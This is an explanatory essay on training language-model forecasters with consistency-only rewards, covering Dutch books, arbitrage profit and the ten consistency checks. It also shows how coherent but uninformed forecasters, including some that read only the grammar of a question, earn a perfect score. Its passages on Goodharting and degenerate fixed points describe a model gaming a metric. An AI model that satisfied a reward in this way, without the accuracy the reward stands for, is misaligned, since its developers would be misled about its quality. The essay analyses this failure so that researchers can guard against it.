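# Degenerate coherent forecasters: how consistency-only rewards collapse, and what the proposed remedies cost

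## What is a consistency reward, and why use one?

A forecaster is any system that answers each question with a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. The forecasters discussed here are mostly large language models. Developers usually train them for accuracy by waiting until the outcome is known and rewarding the model according to how close its number came. A consistency reward instead depends only on how well the forecaster's answers to related questions fit together.

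*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. If those probabilities are treated as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins costs 60 cents. An opponent sells the forecaster one ticket on each candidate and collects $1.20. Only one candidate can win, so the opponent pays back at most $1. The forecaster loses 20 cents if either candidate wins, and $1.20 if a third candidate does. The opponent can work out this profit on the day of the forecast, without any opinion about who will win.

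### Worlds, Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

A world is one logically possible way for all the questions in a set to resolve. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) consider two questions, whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and whether she will win by at least 5%. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, but she cannot win by 5% without also winning by 1%, so there are only three worlds: her margin is at least 5%, at least 1% but below 5%, or below 1% (which includes defeat).

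Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution over the worlds could produce them all. If the three worlds have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, then the probability of a margin of at least 1% is 50%, and the probability of a margin of at least 5% is 30%. A forecaster that gave 30% for at least 1% and 50% for at least 5% would be incoherent, because every world with a margin of at least 5% also has a margin of at least 1%.

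The forecaster would also be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at its own prices that makes it lose money in every outcome. An opponent buys the 1% ticket for 30 cents and sells the 5% ticket for 50 cents, which leaves the opponent 20 cents ahead. If the margin reaches 5%, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it lands between 1% and 5%, only the 1% ticket pays, and the opponent wins a further dollar. Below 1%, neither ticket pays. The opponent therefore makes at least 20 cents in every case.

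The link between incoherence and Dutch books in both examples holds generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned this link in passing, and in 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses his theorem for language models in this form: for any finite collection of events, a set of stated probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the worlds produces it.

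Both halves of the "if and only if" matter for training. An incoherent forecaster can always be made to lose, so a search for Dutch books will detect any incoherence. Since no Dutch book can be made against a coherent forecaster, Andrews points out that once the search finds none, no further test of the same answers could show that the model is irrational.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a possible sure loss makes incoherence irrational. A person can decline the bets, and the same incoherent prices would guarantee her a gain if someone took the other side. Most of this debate doesn't matter for a training reward, because nobody trades with the model and the bets only measure incoherence. But one difficulty still applies, which is that a forecaster can reasonably be unsure of a complicated logical truth, yet any probability below 1 for it counts as incoherent. The reward's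 designer has to list the possible worlds, and the reward then penalizes the forecaster for any doubt about a connection that the list assumes.

### From a Dutch book to a number

Training needs a quantity that shrinks as the answers improve, and the size of the best Dutch book supplies one. Let $p_i$ be the forecaster's probability for event $i$, let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in world $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $b_i$ be the opponent's stake on event $i$, negative for a bet against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the arbitrage profit as

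$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the opponent's profit in world $j$. The minimum over worlds is the opponent's worst-case profit, and the maximum is taken over the stakes to make that profit as large as possible. Without a cap on total stakes, the opponent could double the profit by doubling every bet, so the formula gives profit per unit staked. In the 60/60 case, the opponent's best choice is to stake half a unit against each candidate, which guarantees a profit of 0.10.

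The same number is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest gap on any one question. A profit guaranteed in every world is also guaranteed on average under any distribution over worlds, so we can take the minimum over distributions instead. The minimax theorem then lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. Once a distribution is fixed, the opponent does best by putting the whole stake on the question where the forecaster's probability is furthest from the distribution's, and earns exactly that gap on average. The distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible therefore gives the nearest coherent forecast. For the 60/60 forecaster that forecast is 50/50, and the gap is again 0.10.

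Andrews and Sarkar asked a model for probabilities about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. An opponent who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that same 0.011 would have made them consistent.

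A consistency reward can be the arbitrage profit with a minus sign, so its maximum is zero. Other measures have the same zero point but score violations differently. Paleka and colleagues use one that takes its prices from a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose payouts follow the logarithm of the probability. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the per-stake formula scores both at 0.05. The logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, reflecting the view that an error near certainty is worse.

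Accuracy has to be measured separately from consistency. One measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. This is lowest at $p=q$, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true chance.

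Accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. When one of the two candidates wins, the 60/60 forecaster scores 0.26, and correcting its forecast to 50/50 lowers the score to 0.25 whichever candidate it is. This improvement is real but very small, and it requires no knowledge of the result. A forecaster that said 90/10 would score 0.01 or 0.81 depending on the winner, but its arbitrage profit would be zero in both cases.

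### Why do without outcomes?

Outcomes are a better training signal than consistency when they are available. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. But only questions that have already resolved have outcomes. For one of its comparison models, *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 questions generated from news articles, all with recorded resolution dates between August 2025 and February 2026. Such a set can be made very large, but it can't include questions about what will happen in 2050.

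Older questions are also a problem, because a language model has read about events from before the end of its training data and can recall the answers instead of forecasting them. The cleanest questions are therefore those that resolved between the end of the model's training data and today. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained on such a narrow period may learn patterns specific to that period, such as those of an economic boom, and do badly when conditions change.

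Inside the window, each outcome is a noisy label. If an event with a true chance of 60% happens, the label is 1, and an answer of 100% earns the highest reward. Averaging over many similar questions would reduce the noise, but some events are too rare for this, such as US presidential elections, which happen once every four years. With enough passes over the same data, models trained on outcomes may move their forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

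The record for distant questions is thin. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. Other questions never resolve. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives several examples, including a policy-maker who follows an expert's advice and is unlikely to see what the rejected option would have led to.

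Forecasts of rare events with no fixed date are also hard to score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a volcano, where one must wait for an eruption or for a set period, such as 20 years, to pass without one. The paper's concern is that human forecasters may distort their answers because they value a distant payment less than an early one. A language model has no such impatience, but it needs its reward during the training run, so a 20-year wait rules the question out. Lee and colleagues suggest using later market prices in place of missing outcomes, which helps where a prediction market on the question exists.

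A consistency reward takes the same computation for a question about 2050 as for one about next week. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, and could score models on it in 2024. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The mean arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, compared with 0.0021 for the next trading day in their baseline test, so forecasts on distant questions have plenty of incoherence for training to remove. The supply of questions is also practically unlimited, because a program can generate events together with their logical relations.

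There is also some evidence that accuracy and consistency improve together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model, OpenForecaster, only on resolved questions, and the model's arbitrage violations still fell by 15%. This is expected, since true probabilities are coherent. A consistency reward relies on the reverse inference, from coherence to accuracy, which no theorem supports.

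### Who has proposed it, and with what reservations

Paleka and colleagues suggested that developers could train models to minimise their consistency-violation metrics, but added that this "may or may not" affect forecasting performance. They had built a wrapper around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that asked related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The wrapped model became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also warned that a model in training could "Goodhart" the metric by improving its score without acquiring the quality the score was meant to track. As a possible defence, they suggested an adversary that looks for the checks a forecaster is most likely to fail.

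Lee and colleagues would keep outcomes as the main reward and use coherence only as an auxiliary one. The auxiliary reward would be for sensible answers to related questions, such as whether the candidate will lead the October polls. They worry that a model can earn outcome rewards by moving its guesses towards 0 or 1 without reasoning that justifies the move, and they expect this to be harder to do across several linked questions.

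The most general case for such training comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who trace failures as different as flattery of the user and contradictory factual claims to the habit of training on one input at a time. They propose to score groups of answers jointly. In its simplest version the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\big[\,J(\theta)+\lambda\,\Phi(\theta)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\Phi$ measures consistency, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $J$ is an ordinary objective that ties single answers to data or to an external reward. They include $J$ on purpose, to prevent trivial solutions. Consistency on its own has what Pres and colleagues call "degenerate fixed points", states in which training can settle because the metric is satisfied although the answers are useless. Their example is a model so cautious that it never says enough to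 contradict itself. They see two ways out: train on consistency jointly with a standard objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or apply it afterwards, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour.

Andrews, an economist at MIT, uses the Dutch-book formula itself as the penalty. He also insists that it is a regularizer, a term added to another objective to steer the result, and "not a standalone objective", because a perfectly coherent model may have arbitrary beliefs. He favors this penalty because a model that reduces it to zero satisfies every rule of probability on the questions asked, whereas earlier work tested only selected rules. A month later, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) went further and proposed Dutch books of limited size as both a training objective and a definition of understanding, while acknowledging that the method does not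 by itself make a model smarter.

Current practice follows the cautious version. Yuan and colleagues train a small model to revise another model's forecasts, using three terms of roughly equal weight. A Brier term scores forecasts on the original questions, whose outcomes are known. The other two terms penalize inconsistency and departures from the first forecasts, both on those questions and on machine-written variants for which the method uses no observed outcomes. Because the three terms are used together, it is hard to tell what the consistency term would do alone. The Brier term can't be computed for questions that resolve in decades, because their outcomes aren't known yet.

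De Finetti's theorem implies that every probability distribution over possible worlds earns the full consistency reward, however far it lies from the truth. In a race with exactly two candidates, 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90 all score equally well. Logically linked questions rule out some combinations of answers, but questions with no logical connection impose no constraint, so any set of answers to them is coherent. An accurate forecaster therefore earns the full reward, but so does one that professes total ignorance, one that repeats a fixed base rate, or one that is certain of an invented story.

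## Which forecasters earn a perfect consistency score?

Each world can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every question that resolves yes. The coherent forecasts, which earn the full consistency reward, are the weighted averages of these lists, also called mixtures of worlds. In the margin-of-victory example, the three worlds are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the forecast (0.5, 0.3) is their average with weights of 30%, 20% and 50%. The possible averages fill the triangle whose corners are the three worlds.

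For any set of questions, the worlds are likewise the corners of a shape, called their convex hull, and the coherent forecasts fill it. In a race with exactly two candidates, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shape is a line segment, and the 60/60 forecast lies just off it. Arbitrage profit is the distance to the shape, so the reward rises as a forecast gets closer and stops changing once the forecast reaches it. A training algorithm that follows the slope of the reward then has no slope to follow. The straight line between any two coherent forecasts also stays inside the shape, so a model could drift along it from an accurate forecast to a worthless one and receive the full reward at every step. Any other measure of incoherence has the same problem if it is zero for every coherent forecast.

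Correcting 60/60 to 50/50 reduced the error slightly. An earlier theorem, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* extends, generalizes this result. Replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one lowers the total squared error in every world by at least the square of the distance between them, where distance is now the square root of the summed squared differences. But a model could instead correct 60/60 to 100/0 and receive the same consistency reward. If the second candidate then won, the model's total squared error would rise from 0.52 to 2.

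Logically independent questions are the extreme case, because every combination of yes and no is possible, so $n$ questions have $2^n$ worlds. These are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and the shape between them is the whole cube, so any list of $n$ probabilities is coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to rain in Lagos tomorrow and 0.2 to a rise in Swedish interest rates this month. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.18 for both events, 0.72 for rain alone, 0.02 for the rate rise alone and 0.08 for neither. These four numbers add up to 1 and reproduce the original answers, and multiplying works the same way for any other pair of probabilities. Questions can be logically independent even if they are closely related in practice. A recession usually raises unemployment, but all four combinations of the two are logically possible, so consistency puts no limit on the two answers.

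### The empty optima

The uniform forecaster gives every world the same probability. On logically independent questions, it answers 50% to each, 25% to whether two given events will both happen, and 75% to whether at least one will. The two questions about the margin of victory allow three worlds, each with probability 1/3, so it answers 2/3 for a margin of at least 1% and 1/3 for at least 5%. These answers depend on which other questions are asked. Adding a question about a margin of at least 3% makes four worlds and changes the first two answers to 3/4 and 1/4, although nothing about the candidate has changed. Each set of answers is coherent on its own, so both sets get a perfect score if the reward is computed one set at a time.

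Philosophers know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favors none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimeters. If the three one-centimeter ranges of length are equally likely, the side has a 1/3 chance of being between 1 and 2 centimeters. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimeters, and if the 15 one-unit ranges of area are equally likely, the same possibility, an area between 1 and 4, has a 3/15 chance. So "total ignorance" describes many different forecasters, one for each way of dividing up the possibilities.

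The base-rate forecaster uses a single frequency $r$ as the probability of every event and treats the events as independent. It gives probability $r^2$ to two events both happening and $2r-r^2$ to at least one happening. With $r=0.3$, these are 0.09 and 0.51, which add up to 0.6, the sum of the two single probabilities, as the rules of probability require. If 30% of such questions do resolve yes, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Its forecasts reflect how often such questions resolve yes, but it gives the same probability to a strong favorite and a long shot.

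The consistency reward doesn't depend on whether the frequency is right either. A forecaster with $r=0.9$ is just as coherent, and its expected score on the same questions is 0.57. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the independence assumption holds. Suppose a party has a 30% chance in each of two neighboring states, and the states vote so much alike that its chance of winning both is 25%. The base-rate forecaster gives 9%, which is far too low, but its forecasts are still perfectly coherent.

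The dogmatic forecaster is certain of one world, so it answers every question with 0 or 1. It is coherent whatever events one asks about, because a single possible world settles every question without contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Each corner of the coherent set is a dogmatic forecaster, so ten independent questions allow 1,024 of them. The one that is right about everything earns the same reward as the one that is wrong about everything. Some training runs in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* collapsed to extreme answers of this kind, and others to 50% on every question.

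A false world view can also be elaborate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* mentions a coherent flat-earther, against whom no set of bets based on logic alone can guarantee a profit. Such a forecaster may hold detailed and finely graded opinions. Consider an informed forecaster that puts a recession next year at 10%. It expects unemployment to exceed 6% with probability 60% if there is a recession and 5% if there is not, so its overall probability for high unemployment is

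$$0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.05=0.105.$$

A second forecaster accepts both conditional estimates but is 95% sure that a recession is coming. Its overall probability is

$$0.95\times 0.6+0.05\times 0.05=0.5725.$$

Both forecasters are coherent. The second understands the economy as well as the first and differs in only one belief, but to stay consistent it must carry that mistake into its forecasts of unemployment, bankruptcies, interest rates and everything else a recession affects. It would be hard to recognize from its answers alone, because they vary sensibly from question to question and are neither all extreme nor all cautious.

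### A three-way race

A race with three candidates shows how much coherent forecasters can differ in accuracy. Suppose the true chances of winning are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a forecaster estimates each candidate's chance. Exactly one candidate wins, so there are three possible worlds, and the three probabilities are coherent if and only if they add up to 1.

The informed forecaster reports the true chances, so its expected Brier score on a question with true chance $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which gives 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09 on the three questions and an average of about 0.153. The uniform forecaster gives each candidate a chance of 1/3, so its squared errors are 4/9 on the winner and 1/9 on each loser, an average of about 0.222 whoever wins. A forecaster that is certain the third candidate will win has no error if that happens. In the other 90% of cases, it has a squared error of 1 on two of the three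 questions, so its expected average score is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.153 |
| Certain of the first candidate | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Informed, with the order reversed | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0 | 0.393 |
| Certain of the third candidate | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
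| Informed, but 0.05 too high each time | 0.75, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.156 |

Only the forecaster in the last row loses any reward. Its probabilities add up to 1.15, so an opponent who stakes a third of a unit against each candidate makes 0.05 whoever wins. Yet it is almost as accurate as the informed forecaster and much more accurate than the uniform one. A developer who selected among these six by consistency alone would discard the second most accurate and have no basis for choosing among the rest.

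Certainty about the first candidate is overconfident, but it also scores better than uniform ignorance here because that candidate is a strong favorite. Certainty about an outsider would usually be badly wrong, yet the consistency reward rates both forecasts equally because it includes no information about which candidate is the favorite.

### Relabeling the worlds

The race also shows why no refinement of the formula would solve this. Swapping the names of the first and third candidates turns the informed forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Exactly one of the three still wins, so every set of bets against the old forecast has a counterpart against the new one with the same guaranteed profit. The same is true of incoherent forecasts: 0.75, 0.25 and 0.15 gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05 in either order.

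For logically independent questions, one can instead swap yes and no on any of them and replace the forecaster's $p$ with $1-p$. A series of these swaps can turn any world into any other. For sets of questions with a less regular structure, relabeling may change the score of an incoherent forecast, but coherent forecasts always score zero. So for every coherent forecaster that puts 90% on the true world, a relabeled one puts 90% on a false world and earns the same reward. The formula for arbitrage profit contains the stated probabilities, the stakes and a table of which events happen in which worlds, and none of these depends on which world is real.

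The symmetry also limits what training can achieve with this reward if the model starts with no knowledge. A training method that uses only the logic of the race and treats the three candidates alike is as likely to end at one forecast as at the same forecast with the candidates relabeled, so its average forecast is a third for each candidate. Variation around that average increases the expected squared error, so the method's expected Brier score can be no better than the uniform forecaster's 0.222. If the method always ends up certain of some candidate, its expected score is 0.444, twice as bad. A real language model has prior knowledge that may lead it to a better answer, but the reward adds no information about who will win.

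Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a related result about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The method searches for a feature that behaves as knowledge should, for example by taking opposite values on a statement and its negation. They proved that arbitrary features can also meet this requirement. In their experiments, the methods they tested picked out the most prominent feature, whether or not it had anything to do with truth. They expect future methods to have similar trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. This is plausible, since a character who believes a statement will also reject its negation, even if the belief is false.

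### The problem of the priors

Philosophers have argued about this gap since the 1920s. The economist John Maynard Keynes held that a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis determines how probable the evidence makes the hypothesis. Ramsey answered that he could not see any such relations and that other people disagreed about them. Ramsey and de Finetti took probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief.

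According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, orthodox followers of de Finetti accept only two constraints on these beliefs. They must obey the rules of probability, and a person who learns $E$ must update them by conditioning, which replaces each earlier probability $P(X)$ with $P(X\mid E)$, the probability she already gave to $X$ assuming $E$ is true. The entry objects that beliefs we would normally call crazy, such as complete certainty that a particular sentence rules the universe, can satisfy both constraints. Some subjectivists also require a positive probability for everything that is possible. That excludes the dogmatic forecaster, but it allows a probability of 0.999 for the ruling sentence and forbids a probability of zero. The entry attributes these problems to the extreme subjectivist's lack of an analogue of truth, meaning a standard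 for judging probabilities against the world.

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence, and the problem of the priors is the question of which coherent priors are acceptable. Objective Bayesians think coherence is too weak a requirement, so they add a version of the principle of indifference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for instance, gave equal probabilities to any two descriptions of the world that differ only by a swap of names. Under this rule, a forecaster without evidence about the three-way race would give each candidate a probability of one third. The rule excludes the invented stories, but it selects the uniform forecaster. Uniform probabilities may be right for someone who knows nothing, but a developer wants informed forecasts.

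Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, asks which beliefs would be reasonable after various possible observations and works backward to the priors that would lead to them. This requires a view about how evidence should change beliefs, which coherence alone does not provide.

Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that subjectivism is less permissive than its critics claim. On his reading, de Finetti held that a person's probabilities involve subjective judgment, but also that this judgment must be rigorous and take account of all the available information, which the critics overlook. Berkovitz adds that de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify. This seems to rule out questions about what a rejected policy would have led to, which are among those where a consistency reward looks most attractive.

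Other philosophers compare coherence to deductive logic, which determines what follows from people's premises but not which premises they should choose. Similarly, a consistency reward can correct how a forecaster reasons from one answer to another, but the premises have to come from another source.

### Can evidence do the rest?

The usual defense of subjectivism is that a bad prior does little harm in the long run, because evidence corrects it. Take the forecaster that gives the three candidates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Suppose a poll is four times as likely to show the first candidate ahead if she is going to win as if either rival is. Conditioning on one poll that shows her ahead raises her probability from 10% to 31%. A second such poll, independent of the first, raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%.

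*Essays on Learning and Induction* gives the general result that if two people update by conditioning, and their priors assign probability zero to the same events, both are certain that their opinions will merge as they share more and more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology notes that the merging may take too long to be useful, and that the theorem shows only that the two people are certain it will happen.

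Several of the empty forecasters would not improve even with plenty of evidence. The one that is certain the third candidate will win gives the first a probability of zero, and no number of polls can raise it. If the third candidate withdraws, conditioning on that is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The base-rate forecaster treats all events as independent, so learning how a hundred questions resolved does not change its answer to the next one.

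The uniform forecaster has the same defect if its worlds include the evidence. With three ravens, each either black or not, there are eight worlds, and the forecaster gives each a probability of 1/8. The first raven is black in four of these worlds, and the third is also black in two of those four. So after seeing that the first raven is black, the forecaster still gives the third a 50% chance of being black.

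Carnap preferred a different set of weights. He gave 1/4 to each possible number of black ravens, from none to three, and divided each quarter equally among the worlds with that number. The two worlds in which all the ravens are the same color have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The probability that the first raven is black is still 1/2, but the probability that the first and third are both black is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. After one black raven, the probability that the third is black is therefore 2/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule gives a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$ for another success after $N$ successes in a row. This is also 2/3 after one black raven, and about 99% after a hundred, when the uniform forecaster would still say 50%. Both weightings are coherent, as are infinitely many others, including some in which each black raven seen makes the next one less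 likely to be black.

So the defense requires a prior that evidence can change and some evidence to change it, and a consistency reward supplies neither. Training changes the model's parameters when its answers disagree with one another, without using any observations of the world. The theorem about merging opinions doesn't apply because there is no growing body of shared evidence.

A designer could try to bring conditioning into the reward by asking for conditional probabilities, or by comparing the forecaster's answers with and without a news article in the prompt. Such a check can require the forecaster's answer after reading the article to match the conditional probability it gave beforehand, but it doesn't limit what that probability should be. After a hundred black ravens, a forecaster can say 1%, 50% or 99% and pass, as long as it gave the same conditional probability in advance. These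 checks can't enforce the rule that Berkovitz attributes to de Finetti, to reason carefully from all the available information.

Ramsey proposed a standard that goes further than coherence. He considered a person who sees that a toadstool is yellow and concludes that it is unwholesome. He wrote that the best degree of belief for this person is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Applying this standard requires finding out what happened to people who ate yellow toadstools, and a consistency reward leaves out this kind of information.

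However, a language model has already absorbed a great deal of evidence from its pretraining text before consistency training begins. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) conjectures that, under certain conditions, optimizing coherence from a trained prior is equivalent to training with an explicit accuracy term. If so, the accuracy comes from the evidence in the prior. The model would have to stay close enough to that prior for the evidence to keep influencing its forecasts, but a reward that is the same for every coherent forecast does not favor those closer to the prior.

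## Can more checks rule out the empty answers?

The simplest empty forecaster answers 50% to every question. Unlike the uniform forecaster, it is incoherent, so a consistency reward can penalize it if the designer includes questions that cannot all have a probability of 50%.

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. Each check tests the forecaster's answers to a few related questions, asked separately, against a rule of probability. In the table below, $F$ is the forecaster's answer, $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $F(Q\mid P)$ is the answer to $Q$ assuming that $P$ happens.

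| Check | Rule | With 50% throughout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P)+F(\neg P)=1$ | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | $F(P)=F(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| And-or | $F(P)+F(Q)=F(P\vee Q)+F(P\wedge Q)$ | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0)\le F(P\wedge Q)\le \min(F(P),F(Q))$ | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
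| Or | $\max(F(P),F(Q))\le F(P\vee Q)\le \min(1,\,F(P)+F(Q))$ | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| But | $F(P\vee Q)=F(P)+F(\neg P\wedge Q)$ | 0.5 ≠ 1 | Fail |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\wedge Q)$ | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |
| Double conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)\,F(R\mid P\wedge Q)=F(P\wedge Q\wedge R)$ | 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |
| Expected evidence | $F(P)=F(P\mid Q)F(Q)+F(P\mid \neg Q)(1-F(Q))$ | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |

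A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues name three of these (negation, paraphrase and expected evidence) when they warn that a bad forecaster could overfit a single check this way. The constant answer also passes the "and" and "or" checks because they only set limits. If A and B are each given 50%, "A and B" can be at most 50% and "A or B" must be at least 50%, so answering 50% satisfies both.

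### Why the constant fails

The "but" check shows the failure most simply. The forecaster estimates the chance of a recession next year ($P$), of unemployment above 6% ($Q$) but no recession, and of at least one of $P$ and $Q$. The third event happens whenever either of the first two does, and only then. Since the first two can't both happen, their probabilities must add up to the probability of the third.

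The constant forecaster prices all three tickets at 50 cents. An opponent sells it a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and buys a third of a ticket on "at least one". If there is a recession, the opponent pays out on the recession ticket and collects the same amount on the "at least one" ticket. High unemployment without a recession has the same effect, and if neither happens, no ticket pays. The payouts always cancel, which leaves the opponent with the difference in prices:

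$$\tfrac13\,(0.5+0.5-0.5)=\tfrac16 .$$

The arbitrage profit also measures the distance from these prices to the nearest coherent forecast, so some coherent forecast must be within 1/6 of them on every question. The only such forecast gives 1/3 to each of the first two events and 2/3 to the third. The uniform forecaster gives these same answers when the possible worlds are a recession, high unemployment without a recession, and neither. The smallest change that makes the lazy constant forecaster coherent therefore still leaves it uninformed.

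Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more on the logarithmic measure they use as a violation. The constant forecaster scores about 0.17 on the "but" check, 0.07 on the conditional check and 0.19 on the double conditional, so none of the three failures is marginal.

No constant forecast passes all ten checks. A forecaster that always answers $c$ satisfies the paraphrase, consequence, and-or, "and", "or" and expected evidence checks for every value of $c$. But negation requires $2c=1$, so $c$ must be 0.5, while the "but" rule requires $c=2c$, so $c$ must be 0. The constant 0 comes closest, because it also satisfies the two conditional rules and fails only negation. Without the negation check, a forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0 would get a perfect score.

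*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* found something close to this in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, before any consistency training. With yes-or-no questions in Russian, the median guaranteed profit on a statement and its negation was 0.472, out of a maximum of 0.5. So for at least half of the pairs, the model gave nearly the same extreme answer to both. Yet the median over all the main types of check was only 0.024, because a model that gives the same confident answer to every question automatically passes the paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity checks.

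The mix of checks also affects how to interpret an improved score. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the average violation fell from 0.016 to 0.004 on the "and" check and from 0.010 to 0.003 on the consequence check, but rose on the negation check. A model drifting toward the same low probability for every question would produce the same pattern. That is unlikely here, since the model trained on real outcomes, but these scores alone can't rule it out.

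### Following the grammar

Passing a variety of checks is certainly harder than passing one, but a forecaster can pass all ten with a single number and a few rules about grammar. This counts against Paleka and colleagues' expectation that consistency across a variety of checks "is difficult without a consistent world model".

The wording of their questions shows the logical form, so a forecaster can recognize it without any opinion about the events. One "and" question asks whether "both of the following" will occur, then lists a US law on AI in energy management and a Canadian policy on AI. A conditional question asks whether the space industry will take in more than $1 trillion a year, "given" a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives.

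The base-rate forecaster, which gives every simple event the probability $r$ and treats the events as independent, needs only these rules:

| Form of the question | Answer | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$, alone or given another event | $r$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Not $P$ | $1-r$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $P$ and $Q$ | $r^2$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| $P$ or $Q$ | $2r-r^2$ | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| $Q$ but not $P$ | $r(1-r)$ | 0.25 | 0.21 |
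| $P$ and $Q$ and $R$ | $r^3$ | 0.125 | 0.027 |

The checks that the constant forecaster failed now hold for any $r$. At $r$ = 30%, the "but" rule gives 0.51 = 0.30 + 0.21, the conditional rule gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the double conditional rule gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The expected evidence rule holds because $r\cdot r+r(1-r)=r$. At $r$ = 50%, these are the uniform forecaster's answers to independent questions. The forecaster can answer this way even though it receives each question separately, because each answer depends only on that question's form.

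More checks can expose a forecaster that uses only the grammar of a question. If it gives each of three candidates in a race a base rate of 30%, the probabilities add up to 0.9, but none of the ten checks tests whether the probabilities for a complete list of alternatives add up to 1. Such a check can also catch errors in real systems. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of a commercial decision model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average.

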